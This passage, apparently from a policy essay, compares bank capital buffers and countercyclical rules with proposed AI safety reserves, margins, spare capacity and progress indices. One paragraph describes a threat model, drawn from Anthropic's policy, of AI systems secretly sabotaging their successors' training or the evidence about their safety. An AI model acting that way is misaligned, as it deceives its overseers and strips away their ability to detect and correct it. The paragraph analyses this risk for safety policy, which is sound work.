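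This is a good answer for some parts of the scheme, since an incident report or a shutdown plan can be useful without a precise score. It is a weaker answer for the safety buffers. Bank capital absorbs losses because it is a measurable amount of funding that nobody has to pay back. Without a comparable quantity, the safety buffers are a set of restrictions that a score switches on and off, so they are only as good as the score.

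The pilots would not show whether the scores measure danger, because response times, the uptake of fixes and the quality of disclosure could all improve in the exercises even if the scores were unrelated to it. Mehta's validation plan does not name a result that would lead the coordinator to drop a metric. Even a score that did well in a pilot would have been tested only in calm conditions, which is the weakness Danielsson finds in financial risk models.

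The objection mostly succeeds against binding limits tied to these scores, at least until someone has compared the scores with a good number of real incidents, but not against collecting the reports needed for that comparison. Without scores, officials would still have to decide which models to worry about, and their reasons would be less explicit.

Those who would copy most of bank regulation, those who would borrow only some of its practices and those who distrust the comparison part ways on five questions:

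- What could AI developers or their customers hold in reserve? Capital pays for losses, while the AI proposals mostly offer testing, restrictions and backup systems.
- Should the size of a buffer depend on measured risk? Mehta's design requires it, and Danielsson's argument counts against it.
- How did bank buffers perform in real crises, and how much of the credit belongs to the governments and central banks behind them?
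- Do scenario tests find what nobody expected, or only what their designers thought to include?
- Who would keep the buffers in place during long periods when nothing goes wrong?

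## What could be held in reserve against AI failures

Bank capital has four properties that suit a regulator who does not know what will go wrong. It absorbs losses of any kind, accountants can count it, it is in place before the loss, and the bank that took the risk holds it, so the bank's owners bear losses first. An AI safety buffer is spare protective capacity that a developer or its customers must have before anyone has shown a specific danger. It would need most of capital's properties to serve the same purpose.

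The possible reserves are money, a margin below dangerous levels of capability, spare capacity at AI developers, and everyone else's ability to cope when AI fails. Mehta's buffers combine several of these with restrictions on how a company may use a model.

### Money

A reserve of money is the most literal copy of bank capital. In 2026 a former bank trader who now works on explainable AI proposed that developers keep a reserve equal to a share of their token revenue, which is what customers pay for the text that a model reads and writes. The share would rise with the model's capability and fall with the amount of its behaviour that anyone can verify. The percentages are illustrative:

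| Type of model | Evidence about its behaviour | Reserve as a share of token revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Specialised, confined to one field | Formal proofs cover more than 80% of its outputs | 1–3% |
| General frontier model | Passes standard evaluations and outside red-teaming | 5–10% |
| Highly capable and autonomous | Nobody can verify its reasoning | 20–35% or more |

An opaque model would tie up more money, so investors would value its developer less, which would give the developer a reason to make the model easier to check.

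OpenAI ended November with annualized revenue of $50 billion, according to *OpenAI's Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026). If all of that were token revenue from top-tier models, OpenAI's reserve would be 20% to 35% of it, or $10 billion to $17.5 billion. The actual reserve would be lower because some of the revenue comes from advertising and other products.

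That would pay for a serious accident. American state bills on frontier AI typically define a catastrophe as at least $1 billion in damage or 50 to 100 deaths, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of AI laws by the Washington think tank CSIS. If a coding agent corrupted the records of thousands of businesses, and they spent $8 billion restoring them, even the smaller reserve could repay them in full. But if terrorists used a model to help start a pandemic, a fund of $17.5 billion would come to about $2 for each person alive, and money could not undo the deaths.

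Revenue is also a poor guide to how much damage a model can do. A company would hold no reserve for a model it uses only for its own research or a powerful model it gives away, because neither earns money from customers. OpenAI's revenue was 20% below its target of about $62.5 billion. Had it met the target, the top rate would have required a reserve of $21.9 billion instead of $17.5 billion, though its models would have been no more dangerous.

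A critic of the proposal objected that regulators make banks keep capital because bank lending directly exposes the economy to financial losses, while people worried about misaligned AI mostly fear extinction or lost livelihoods. The former trader agreed that those harms matter more, but replied that financial cost is the part policymakers can control. A developer's reserve would also be harder to draw on than a bank's capital. Bad loans reduce a bank's own capital without anyone having to sue, but when a model damages a hospital's records, the loss falls on the hospital, and the reserve does not help until the developer pays under a contract, a court ruling or a regulator's order.

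Liability law might not make AI companies pay for unforeseeable accidents. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as arguing that AI companies should answer for harm when they fail to exercise reasonable care. Under that rule, a careful company would owe nothing for an accident nobody could have foreseen, which is the kind of loss a buffer is meant to cover. To work like bank capital, the reserve would have to pay out regardless of fault.

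The reserve would also have to consist of cash or securities that are easy to sell. A bank can lend out its owners' money because most of its loans keep their value when one goes bad. An AI developer spends its owners' money on computing and training, and the incident that produced the claims could make the resulting model worthless. Locking up cash is expensive for a company that is already losing money. Landymore puts OpenAI's operating loss at $13.5 billion in the latest quarter, so the reserve would equal roughly two to four months of ordinary losses. OpenAI was reportedly struggling to complete a $20 billion funding round, while Anthropic had just raised $81 billion by selling shares. The same percentage would therefore be a much heavier burden for OpenAI than for Anthropic.

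Compulsory insurance would cost each developer less up front, because an insurer can back many policies with one fund. That only works if the developers rarely fail together. Suppose an insurer covers ten developers for $10 billion each, and each has a 2% chance of a full claim in any year. If the failures are independent, three or more claims arrive in fewer than one year in a thousand, so a fund of $20 billion is nearly always enough. If the developers share a flaw that makes them all fail at once, the insurer needs $100 billion in one year out of 50. Claims average $2 billion a year in both cases. Insurers also set premiums from records of past losses, and frontier AI has few. The former trader doubts that anyone would want to sell protection against misalignment.

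A bond is money that a developer deposits and would lose under stated conditions. The bond Mengesha suggests would encourage good conduct but would not pay for the damage from a disaster, since a developer that kept the promises in its response plan would still get the deposit back.

### A margin below the danger level

A developer can also stop, or add safeguards, before its model reaches a level it considers dangerous. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) explicitly calls for this. The code is voluntary, but CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, thinks it may show which norms will shape expectations elsewhere.

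A developer that signs the code sets tiers for each serious risk, based mainly on what a model can do, including at least one tier that its model has not reached. When deciding whether the risk is acceptable, it adds a safety margin in case the model improves after the assessment, the testers failed to draw out everything it can do, or users get around the safeguards. If the risk is unacceptable, or soon will be, the developer agrees to add safeguards and, where necessary, to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It also reports its margins to the EU's AI Office.

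The code leaves the size of the margin to the developer. Suppose a model would be dangerous once it could complete 60% of the tasks in a hacking test, and it now completes 40%. The testers think they may have missed 8 points of ability, and they expect better tools to add 10 more before the next assessment. That makes 58%, so the developer can go ahead. If the developer allows another 5 points for weak safeguards, the total is 63% and it has to stop.

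Unlike a bank's capital, a margin of 20 points is the gap between two estimates, of where the model stands and where danger begins, and an error in either could remove it without anyone noticing. Anthropic's first safety policy, from 2023, ran into this difficulty. It called for a sixfold "scaling buffer", meaning roughly that tests should give warning before a model's training computation came within a factor of six of the danger level. In October 2024 Anthropic acknowledged that it had not designed its tests in one domain to establish that buffer, and that its techniques could not predict such buffers with confidence. It had used rough predictions instead.

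Measurement has not become easier since. In February 2026 the company reported that it was increasingly hard to rule out that its models had crossed its threshold for automating AI research. It had already decided to write a report on sabotage risk for every clearly more capable model, whether or not it thought the model had crossed the threshold, which is a sensible way to apply a margin when measurement is poor. METR, an independent evaluator, later had similar trouble in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), for which Anthropic shared extensive private data. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed an early warning threshold.

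Anthropic has also loosened its commitments about what it will do when it reaches a threshold. In 2023 it promised to pause development if its models outran its safety procedures, as PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* puts it, but it dropped that promise in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who said that unilateral commitments made no sense if competitors were "blazing ahead". According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI, the company did not lower any existing safeguard, but it turned some of the stronger ones it had planned into recommendations for the whole industry.

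Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) still commits the company to delaying a highly capable model until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. The commitment applies when Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, and it lapses once the company no longer believes it has a significant lead. Anthropic may also choose to pause at other times. It argues that if a careful developer stops alone, the least careful ones set the pace. Banks face the same temptation to match their rivals, but the law requires each bank to keep its buffer whatever the others do.

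*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a plan from the American advocacy group ARI, would put minimum safety standards into federal law. Regulators would update the standards regularly but could never lower the public's safety margin from one cycle to the next. Bank regulators, by contrast, let banks run down their buffers in a crisis, because that is how the buffers absorb losses. Reducing an AI model's safety margin absorbs no losses and only brings the model closer to danger, so a rule that the margin may never shrink makes more sense for AI than for banks.

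### Spare capacity inside developers

A developer that discovers a serious flaw needs people to find the cause, computing power to retrain and test the model, and time to finish the work. If it has already committed all of these to the next release, it must delay either the release or the repair.

Suppose the repair will take 600 days of one engineer's work, and the company has a safety team of 60. If the company keeps 5% of the team's time free, the equivalent of three people, the repair takes 200 working days. If it keeps 20% free, the repair takes 50. Real projects do not speed up in proportion to the number of people added, but the difference would still be large. The spare engineers can do other work in the meantime, as long as they can put it down at short notice.

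Staff and computing power are much easier to measure than a model's robustness, though a company could relabel ordinary product work as safety work. Developers generally have not promised fixed amounts of either for safety. Anthropic's policy, for example, makes one officer responsible for overseeing "the allocation of sufficient resources" but does not specify what share of any resource would be sufficient.

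Anthropic has recently set aside time more visibly than any other resource. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company postponed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks, chiefly to protect the model from theft and to improve its alignment. No incident had prompted the delay. Amodei, Anthropic's CEO, called it very substantial because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A six-week delay would use up nearly half of a three-month lead. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company had also paused the general release of new advanced models.

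In September, Amodei had made the case for such delays in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), arguing that investing in risk prevention was no longer enough and that developers also had to slow the growth in capabilities so that prevention could keep up. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei still rejected a complete halt as infeasible and undesirable.

Unlike a postponement, which gives a company time for work it already knows it has to do, a reserve of time would also cover surprises. The closest thing to such a reserve is a waiting period that Anthropic is adopting as an experiment. After training any model that advances the frontier, the company will wait 14 days before using it in research to improve the capabilities of later models. Like the conservation buffer in banking, the wait applies before anyone has found a problem. Two weeks may be too short to reveal a flaw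 that appears only after months of use, and no outside authority requires the wait.

A government could impose a longer one. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests a temporary ban on improving frontier models, which officials might enforce by making companies spend all their computing power on running existing models. Safety research that involves training models would presumably need an exemption, because otherwise researchers would lack the computing power to use the extra time.

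The ability to withdraw a model is another kind of spare capacity. Withdrawing a model limits damage that has already begun, once someone notices it, whatever the cause. The developer has to prepare by keeping an older model to switch to, enough computing power to run it, and a list of customers for whom a sudden loss of service would be dangerous. The developer can't recall copies that people have downloaded or stolen.

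Legislators have been reluctant to require that developers be able to shut their models down fully. CSIS reports that California's governor vetoed a 2024 bill that would have done so, and that none of the newer bills in California, Illinois, Michigan or New York include this requirement. ARI's plan would let senior officials halt a model's development or recall it in an emergency, but the order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it.

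### Resilience among those who depend on AI

Mengesha doubts that even prevention working 99% of the time would contain every failure. If 100 independent threats each had a 1% chance of getting through, the chance that at least one did would be 63%. People other than the developers therefore need some way to carry on when a model fails or somebody uses it against them.

On 12 June 2026, according to CSIS, a US export directive blocked people who were not US citizens from using two of Anthropic's models, Mythos and Fable. Such a directive can cut off foreign customers even if the models work properly. A business that could return to manual work or switch to another supplier would have had some protection, and the same fallback would also help after a technical fault, a cyberattack or the developer's bankruptcy. Resilience is closer to bank capital than a safety margin is, because it helps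 whatever the cause of the failure.

A second supplier helps less if both tend to fail at once. Suppose a hospital uses two AI services, each of which is down on 1% of days. If their failures are independent, both are down about one day in 27 years. If the second is down on 40% of the days when the first is, the hospital has no service for about a day and a half every year. That is less than the three or four days a year it would lose with one supplier, but far more than a planner who assumed independence would expect. Kim and colleagues found that models from different companies also share mistakes, so staff who can do the work themselves are a more reliable fallback, if they keep in practice.

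The scarce resource in defending against cyberattacks is the capacity to repair software. Mythos could reportedly find thousands of vulnerabilities in major operating systems by itself, and Amodei warned in June 2026 that such abilities could disrupt the financial sector and critical infrastructure. If a software company learns of 1,000 flaws at once and can fix 50 a week, the last repair comes after 20 weeks and the average flaw stays open for about ten. Doubling the number of qualified engineers cuts that average to about five weeks. Faster repair protects customers whether the attacker is a criminal, a government or a model acting by itself.

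A drill can measure a hospital's resilience, which doesn't appear on a balance sheet. The hospital could switch its AI systems off for a day and count how many operations went ahead. But a drill starts with someone announcing that the system is off. If a model recommended slightly wrong doses for six months without anyone noticing, the hospital would not switch to its fallback, and patients would be harmed.

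The larger weakness is that the people who need resilience are mostly not the people who create the risk. A hospital that trains its staff to work without AI pays to prepare for a developer's possible failure, but this gives the developer no more reason to be careful. Mengesha notes that companies tend to spend too little on such preparations because they bear the full cost while the benefits are spread across society. Rules could shift some of the cost. As an alternative to reserves at developers, the former trader suggested that regulators charge companies for the misalignment of the models they use. Companies would then prefer safer models, and developers would have to compete on alignment as well as on ability and price.

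### Which losses each reserve could absorb

None of the candidates has all the properties of capital.

| Reserve | Works whatever the cause? | Easy to count? | Sits with the risk-taker? | What it could absorb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Money | Yes, if payment does not depend on fault | Yes | Yes | Damage that money can repair, up to the size of the fund |
| Safety margin | Only for dangers that tests can measure | No | Yes | Errors in assessing a model, but no actual losses |
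| Spare capacity at developers | For most failures that someone notices | Mostly | Yes | Failures that a repair or withdrawal can stop in time |
| Resilience of users | For most failures that someone notices | Partly, through drills | No | Interruptions, and damage that users can undo |

A regulator could put all of these reserves in place before a failure, and they would work best together. If a widely used model began corrupting files, the developer's spare capacity would shorten the incident, users' backups would limit the damage, and the money set aside would pay for the remaining losses. A bank's capital ratio is supposed to show whether the bank has enough capital, but no single number would show whether this combination of reserves was large enough.

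### Harm that nobody can undo

A reserve is only useful if there is time after a disaster to use and refill it. If an accident costing $10 billion happens about once in 20 years, a developer can pay for it from a fund and rebuild the fund by saving $500 million a year. But after human extinction, there would be nobody left to compensate. A reserve might still discourage a company from taking such risks, but only up to a point, because the company can't lose more than everything it owns, however bad the disaster is.

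Some irreversible harms could begin without visible loss. Anthropic's policy describes AI systems that sabotage the training of their successors, or the evidence about their safety, in ways that permanently raise the odds of a later catastrophe. It notes that such sabotage would generally have to go unnoticed to be irreversible. Users would not know to switch to a fallback, and insurers would receive no claims. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) therefore assesses reversible and irreversible threats separately.

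For harms like these, only measures that make the event less likely are useful. Mengesha wants much more investment in responding to failures but accepts that prevention should still come first for existential risks. Prevention brings back some of the difficulty that capital was supposed to avoid, because someone has to decide what to prevent. Some precautions need less foresight than others. Keeping a model away from outside networks, protecting it from theft and waiting before using it to build its successor reduce several dangers, including some that nobody has thought of. The safety margin and the waiting period belong here, although they absorb no losses.

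Preventing an irreversible catastrophe also depends on every developer, whereas a hospital that can work without AI is protected even if no other hospital is. Suppose ten developers each have an independent 1% chance a year of causing such a catastrophe. The chance that at least one does is 9.6% a year. If one developer eliminates its own risk, that chance falls only to 8.6%.

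## Whether a buffer should depend on measured risk

Spare engineers at a developer, or hospital staff who can work without AI, help only if they are in place before the failure. A regulator could require them at all times, or only when some measure suggests that danger is rising. Requiring them only at those times costs less in quiet periods, but it makes the regulator rely on forecasts again, because the buffer won't be there if the measure misses the danger. Bank regulators have tested the second option with the countercyclical buffer, and they have a similar argument about risk weights.

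### The Basel formula

National authorities set the countercyclical buffer, and the Basel Committee's *Guidance for national authorities operating the countercyclical capital buffer* (2010) gives them a formula as a starting point. An authority first adds up the debts of households and non-financial companies and divides the total by GDP, the country's annual output. It counts debts to all lenders, because a lending boom can hurt banks that did not cause it. It then subtracts the long-run trend of this ratio. The difference is the credit-to-GDP gap, which determines the buffer:

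- If the gap is 2 percentage points or less, the buffer is zero.
- If the gap is 10 points or more, the buffer is 2.5% of risk-weighted assets.
- Between those points, the buffer is 2.5% × (gap − 2) ÷ 8.

Suppose private debt is 156% of GDP and the trend is 150%. The gap is 6 points, so the formula gives a buffer of 2.5% × (6 − 2) ÷ 8 = 1.25%. The example bank from the first section, with risk-weighted assets of 600, would need another 7.5 of common equity.

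The trend comes from the Hodrick-Prescott filter, a standard method for drawing a smooth line through uneven data. The Basel Committee sets the filter so that the trend changes very slowly, because lending booms and busts last much longer than ordinary business cycles. For each quarter, the calculation uses only data up to that quarter, as an official at the time would have had to do.

The formula is not binding. Authorities should publish the gap and explain their decisions, but they can give other evidence more weight. The Basel Committee warns, for example, that the gap can widen just because GDP has fallen.

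### How well the gap warns of crises

The Basel Committee chose the gap after a 2010 study by Mathias Drehmann, Claudio Borio and three co-authors compared it with other signals. Credit tended to rise smoothly and well above its trend before the most serious crises. Share and property prices also rose above trend, but they fell back long before banks were in trouble, so a buffer tied to them would have shrunk too early. Bank losses were low in all good years, so they did not distinguish a mild boom from a dangerous one. The extra interest that companies pay on their bonds gave a clear warning before 2007 but did worse in earlier American cycles.

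A signal that looks clear in a historical chart may have been less clear at the time. In *The unreliability of credit-to-GDP ratio gaps in real-time*, Edge and Meisenzahl (2011) calculated the US credit-to-GDP gap for each quarter from the data available at the time, then compared it with the gap for the same quarter calculated from all the data up to 2010. The revisions were about as large as the gap itself. Corrections to the underlying statistics explained little of the revision. Most of it came from changes in the estimated trend, because at the end of a series it is hard to tell whether a rise is a temporary excess or a lasting change.

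In the example above, the official estimates a trend of 150% and sets a buffer of 1.25%. Suppose debt then stays high for years without trouble, and the filter, rerun with the later data, puts the original quarter's trend at 155%. The revised gap is 1 point, for which the formula requires no buffer. Edge and Meisenzahl found two false alarms of this kind, in late 2001 and the second quarter of 2003. Higher buffers would have slowed an economy recovering from a recession. They estimated that banks might have withheld a large volume of loans, though loan interest rates would have risen only modestly.

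*The credit-to-GDP gap and countercyclical capital buffers* accepts many of the criticisms of the gap but argues that some critics misunderstand its role. It finds that the gap is a robust single indicator of growing financial weakness across many countries and crises. This defence is reasonable, because an indicator that usually rises before a crisis is useful even if it measures the size of the risk poorly, and because Edge and Meisenzahl studied only one country. There is fairly good evidence that the gap widens before crises caused by lending booms, but much less reason to rely on it to decide whether a buffer should be 1.25% or zero.

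Even a perfectly timed warning might not have produced a large enough buffer, because the formula caps the buffer at 2.5%. The Basel Committee's *Range of practices in implementing a positive neutral countercyclical capital buffer* (2024) reports a Bank of England calculation that British banks would have needed a countercyclical buffer of 3.5% to 5% in 2007 to absorb their losses without severely restricting lending.

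### Nearly empty buffers in 2020

Just before the pandemic, countercyclical buffers in the euro area were only 0.1% of risk-weighted assets, according to figures from the area's banking supervisor reported in *Banks question capital buffers after stressful year* (Davies, 2020). At that rate, the example bank's buffer would be 0.6, compared with its unforeseen loss of 15.

Behn, Pereira and colleagues (2023), in *A positive neutral rate for the countercyclical capital buffer*, calculate that authorities in the banking union released more than €140 billion of capital when the pandemic began. Only €6 billion of it came from countries' countercyclical buffers. Officials had to find the rest elsewhere, mostly by improvising changes to the requirements for individual banks, which may not be possible in the next crisis.

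When the Basel Committee surveyed its members in 2019, those without a buffer appeared either to think that credit growth did not justify one or to prefer other tools, so misreading the gap was not the main reason the buffers were so small. No lending boom caused the pandemic, so an authority could have followed the formula correctly and still had nothing to release. Up to 2022, the committee's members had never released the buffer because of a credit bust. The first two releases followed political events, one of them Britain's vote to leave the European Union, and the rest followed the pandemic.

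Bank losses before the pandemic support the same conclusion. Behn and colleagues studied 232 banks in 14 countries around the banking crises of 2005–19, using a broader indicator of financial risk than the credit gap. Many banks suffered material losses in countries where the indicator had been high beforehand, as did a smaller but still sizeable share in countries where it had been below its alarm level. The indicator was informative, but a buffer activated only when it reached that level would have left many banks without protection.

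A measure of risk also has to detect danger early, because credit figures arrive late and banks then get up to a year's notice before a higher buffer takes effect. If the figures take three months to compile and the authority takes another three to decide, a buffer with a year's notice takes effect 18 months after the danger first appears in the economy.

### Buffers that start above zero

Many authorities have since adopted a positive neutral rate, which keeps the countercyclical buffer above zero even when risks look normal. Britain did this first, setting a rate of 1% in 2016 and raising it to 2% in 2019. Its reasons were that officials find it hard to judge risk across the system and that banks can't build up capital quickly once the danger is obvious.

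The ESRB, the European Union's board for system-wide financial risk, counted 17 countries in the European Economic Area that had adopted the approach by March 2026. Two of them, Denmark and Norway, have no explicit target. The table combines the ESRB's update with the Basel Committee's international list.

| Neutral rate | Where |
|---|---|
| 2% | Netherlands, Poland, Sweden, United Kingdom |
| 1.5% | Ireland |
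| 1% | Australia, Czech Republic, Estonia, Hong Kong, Hungary, Latvia, Lithuania, Slovenia, South Africa (proposed in 2024), Spain |
| 0.5% | Greece, and Cyprus as a minimum |

Authorities can still set a higher rate when they see more risk. The Czech National Bank's rate of 1.5% is half a percentage point above its neutral rate. Bulgaria will raise its rate to 2.25% in 2027, partly because of strong credit growth, and the ECB's *Macroprudential measures* lists an increase to the same level in Croatia from October 2027. The ESRB reports that the capital euro-area banks held in countercyclical buffers grew by €82.4 billion between the third quarters of 2022 and 2025, almost 14 times what authorities had been able to release from domestic buffers in 2020.

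A neutral rate does not always raise the capital required at the top of a boom. Suppose that, without a neutral rate, a country would raise its buffer from zero to 2.5%. With a neutral rate of 1%, it could start at 1% and still stop at 2.5%, or it could add the extra point throughout and reach 3.5%. The Basel Committee found examples of both approaches. According to the ECB (2025), European authorities with a neutral rate do not expect it to raise requirements at the peak. They see it mainly as protection against acting too late.

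Officials no longer have to predict when the next shock will come, but they still have to estimate how bad it could be. The Dutch central bank based its 2% buffer partly on the worst accumulated losses of Dutch banks between 2007 and 2016, which came to €12 billion. Several other authorities used stress tests.

### Simple rules and risk weights

Critics have made a similar case against risk weights, which are also measurements that determine the size of a buffer. *The dog and the frisbee* (2012), by Andrew Haldane and Vasileios Madouros of the Bank of England, argued that regulators should answer uncertainty with simpler rules. A dog can catch a frisbee by running so that it sees the frisbee at about the same angle, without calculating wind speed or spin. A detailed risk model needs far more information. If it has many settings and only a few years of data, it will fit chance patterns in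 those years and do badly when conditions change.

Haldane and Madouros compared about 100 large banks at the end of 2006. The leverage ratio, which ignores risk weights, was better than the risk-weighted ratio at separating the banks that later failed from those that survived. This is strong evidence that the risk weights of the time were poor, but weaker evidence that a leverage ratio would work as well if it were the main rule. Most countries did not yet enforce one, so banks had little reason to manipulate it.

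Anat Admati and Martin Hellwig would make the measurement of risk matter less by requiring much more capital. Their range of 20% to 30% of total assets would give the example bank 200 to 300 of capital instead of 60. Suppose the bank has 250 and loses 15. Its assets fall to 985 and its capital to 235. To return to a ratio of 25%, it must cut its assets by 45, to 940. If it had started with capital of 60 and a target of 6%, the same loss would force it to cut its assets by 235. Bankers object that capital is expensive. Admati and Hellwig reply that shareholders in a safer bank should accept lower returns, and that banks find debt cheap partly because of tax breaks and expected rescues.

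The main objection to a flat rule is that it rewards risk-taking. Suppose a bank must have capital of 6% of its assets, whatever they are. With capital of 60, it can buy government bonds worth 1,000 and earn 5 a year after costs, or make risky loans worth 1,000 and earn 15 in a normal year. The owners get a return of about 8% from the bonds and 25% from the loans, so they have an incentive to choose the loans. Risk weights reduce this incentive by requiring more capital for the loans. A much higher flat requirement also reduces it, because the owners would bear more of any losses.

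Basel III combines a risk-weighted capital requirement with a leverage ratio that serves as a floor. The floor matters most for banks with low average risk weights, which also have the most to lose if the weights are wrong.

AI regulators would face the same choice. A flat rule might require every frontier developer to keep 10% of its safety staff free and wait 30 days before using a new model to build the next one. Nobody would need to calculate a robustness score. But the rule would treat a model in a sealed research environment the same as an agent with free access to the internet, so it would give developers no reason to choose the safer option. Mehta's scheme would require a larger buffer for the agent, if the scores were accurate.

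A floor could limit the damage from wrong scores. A mistake in Mehta's standard scoring tables would affect every developer, but a floor like the leverage ratio would not depend on the scores. Suppose two companies each have a safety team of 60, and based on their scores the first must keep 3 people free and the second 15. A 10% floor would raise the first company's minimum to 6. If its model turned out to be far more dangerous than its score indicated, it would have twice as many people available as the score alone required.

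### Measuring the speed of AI progress

Mehta's surge index, which tracks growth in the leading developers' combined ECAR, would serve the same purpose as the credit gap. Evidence from late 2026 suggests that the index would be hard to interpret. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, METR estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, METR found from OpenAI's figures that the error of OpenAI's base models in predicting unseen code had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025.

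By contrast, Google DeepMind reported in October that it had seen no significant speed-up, according to the news site Decrypt. Its internal measure of capability had risen at a steady rate, and it credited one new model's unusually high score to more computing power and organisational investment. In late November, The News International reported that the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, had called AI's help in building successor models a major factor in recent gains.

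A rule like the Basel formula might require no extra buffer when progress is at its normal speed and a full buffer at three times that speed, with the buffer rising proportionally in between. Under this rule, Google DeepMind's report would lead to no buffer, METR's estimate for Anthropic to half a buffer, and its calculation for OpenAI to a full one. All three findings could be correct, since they describe different companies and measure different things. A regulator who wanted one buffer for the whole industry would have to choose among them or average them, and that choice would affect the buffer's size more than the formula would.

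ECAR might miss much of this acceleration. METR thinks most of Anthropic's speed-up probably came from AI helping with research. If that help led to better training methods rather than larger training runs, ECAR would hardly change unless the coordinator adjusted its computation figures for the better methods. Mehta's extra indicators, such as scores on standard tests of AI agents, would be more likely to detect it.

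The evidence is also less public in AI than in banking. Countries publish their credit and GDP figures, so anyone can recalculate the credit-to-GDP gap. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that it could help other developers speed up. A government coordinator could see such evidence in confidence, but outsiders could not check its decision, which would defeat the purpose of a public index.

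Estimates of AI progress can also change quickly. In November, METR concluded that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration. Anthropic tries to anticipate this problem in its own policy with a threshold that applies if the company observes or expects a large speed-up. On 10 November, it said in a securities filing that it had met the threshold because of what it expected from future models, not what it had observed. A trigger based on expectations can take effect earlier, but it depends on a forecast, and in this case the company subject to the rule makes that forecast.

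The Basel Committee could at least choose its thresholds of 2 and 10 points by looking at past banking crises. AI has no comparable record of disasters to show how fast progress must be before it becomes dangerous.

### Progress without a downturn

Lending booms eventually end, which is when officials know to release the buffer. AI capabilities have shown no regular downturn. Mehta accepts that they may rise continuously and uses "cycle" to mean that they rise faster at some times than at others, so the surge index is a growth rate. The Basel Committee had considered credit growth but preferred the gap, partly because the gap is steadier from quarter to quarter. The gap also stays wide while debt is far above its trend, even if nobody is borrowing more.

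Suppose the industry's combined ECAR doubles from 4 × 10²⁶ to 8 × 10²⁶ in one year and stays there the next. Annual growth drops from 100% to zero, so the surge part of the buffer lapses, although by Mehta's measure the models could still do twice as much damage as before the doubling. The buffers that depend on each model's ECAR would remain. Relaxing the surge part could make sense because slower progress gives testers time to catch up, but the index does not measure whether they have.

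The credit gap compares debt with the size of the economy. A closer counterpart for AI would compare what models can do with people's capacity to check them and repair any damage they cause, but nobody has a good measure of that capacity.

Releasing a buffer would also mean different things for different kinds of protection. A bank regulator releases capital when banks take losses so that they can keep lending. In an AI incident, a developer should likewise be free to use its spare engineers at once, however fast the industry is progressing. But restrictions on a model's network access should usually tighten during an incident, and relaxing them just because progress had slowed could be dangerous.

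### Constant and indicator-led buffers compared

A buffer required only when an indicator signals risk costs less than a constant one, but whether the saving is worthwhile depends on how often the indicator misses a disaster. Suppose a buffer costs $4 million a year and would prevent $100 million of damage in a disaster that happens on average once in 20 years. A permanent buffer would prevent an average of $5 million of damage a year, for a net benefit of $1 million a year.

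Now suppose an indicator switches the buffer on a quarter of the time, so that it costs $1 million a year. To do better than the constant buffer, this switched buffer must be on for more than 40% of disasters, which might be possible if the indicator has some skill. But if keeping the buffer on permanently cost only $1 million a year, the switched buffer would have to be on for more than 85% of disasters. The case for switching a buffer off is therefore weaker when the buffer is cheap compared with the damage it prevents.

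Constant requirements suit protection that is fairly cheap or takes a long time to build. In the week after an index rises, a hospital can't train its staff to work without AI, and a developer can't hire experienced safety engineers. A company can limit a model's tools or network access within hours, but those limits may be burdensome to keep in place all the time. An imperfect indicator can be useful for deciding when to impose them, especially if a false alarm means losing only a few days of work.

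The Basel Committee notes that after a large shock, banks may cut lending because they can't rebuild their capital fast enough to meet a constant requirement. Risk weights can make this worse by rising in the downturn. A rule that an AI developer must always have six engineers free would fail in a similar way if it penalised the company for using them in an emergency. The rule would have to let the company use them and give it time to replace them.

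The banking record therefore supports a constant base buffer that is increased when danger appears to be growing, which is roughly what countries with positive neutral rates now have. Mehta's scheme could adopt this by requiring every frontier developer to hold some spare capacity, whatever its scores, and using the surge index only for additional restrictions. Choosing the size of the base would be harder than it was for the Dutch central bank, which had €12 billion of past losses to work from. An AI regulator would have to start with a rough figure and revise it as it learned from incidents how much capacity developers and their customers had needed.

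## How buffers performed in crises and what stood behind them

The size of a buffer matters only if the buffer works in a crisis. After its loss of 15, the example bank in the first section could either run down its buffer or cut lending to protect its capital ratio. Running down the buffer would do less damage to the economy, but we can learn only from experience which choice real banks make and how much of the rescue others have to provide.

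### Bank capital and crises since 1870

*Bank Capital Redux* (Jordà, Richter and colleagues, 2017) assembles yearly balance sheets for the banking systems of 17 advanced economies from 1870 to 2015. It measures capital as a share of total assets, without risk weights. The average ratio fell from about 30% in the late nineteenth century to less than 10% just after the Second World War, and has stayed between 5% and 10% since. The data therefore include banking systems with far more capital than regulators require today.

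They first asked whether crises began less often when banks had more capital. Their model estimated the chance that a systemic crisis would begin in a given country and year, based mainly on the previous year's capital ratio and lending growth over the previous five years. They counted a crisis whenever a significant part of the banking system failed or needed a government rescue.

More capital did not make crises rarer. Over the whole period, a capital ratio 2 percentage points higher was associated with a yearly crisis risk about a third of a percentage point higher, and the data since the Second World War show no reliable relationship in either direction. American banks had capital worth 11% of their assets at the end of 1929 and 8% at the end of 2007, and a crisis followed both times. Rapid growth in lending was a much better predictor of crises than the capital ratio.

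This does not mean that capital causes crises. Banks with riskier loans may choose to hold more capital, or their creditors may insist on it, which would hide any protective effect. Jordà and colleagues added several measures of risk to the model, but the result changed little. When they used only the differences in capital that came from banks' past profits, they found a slight protective effect, but it was too weak to rely on.

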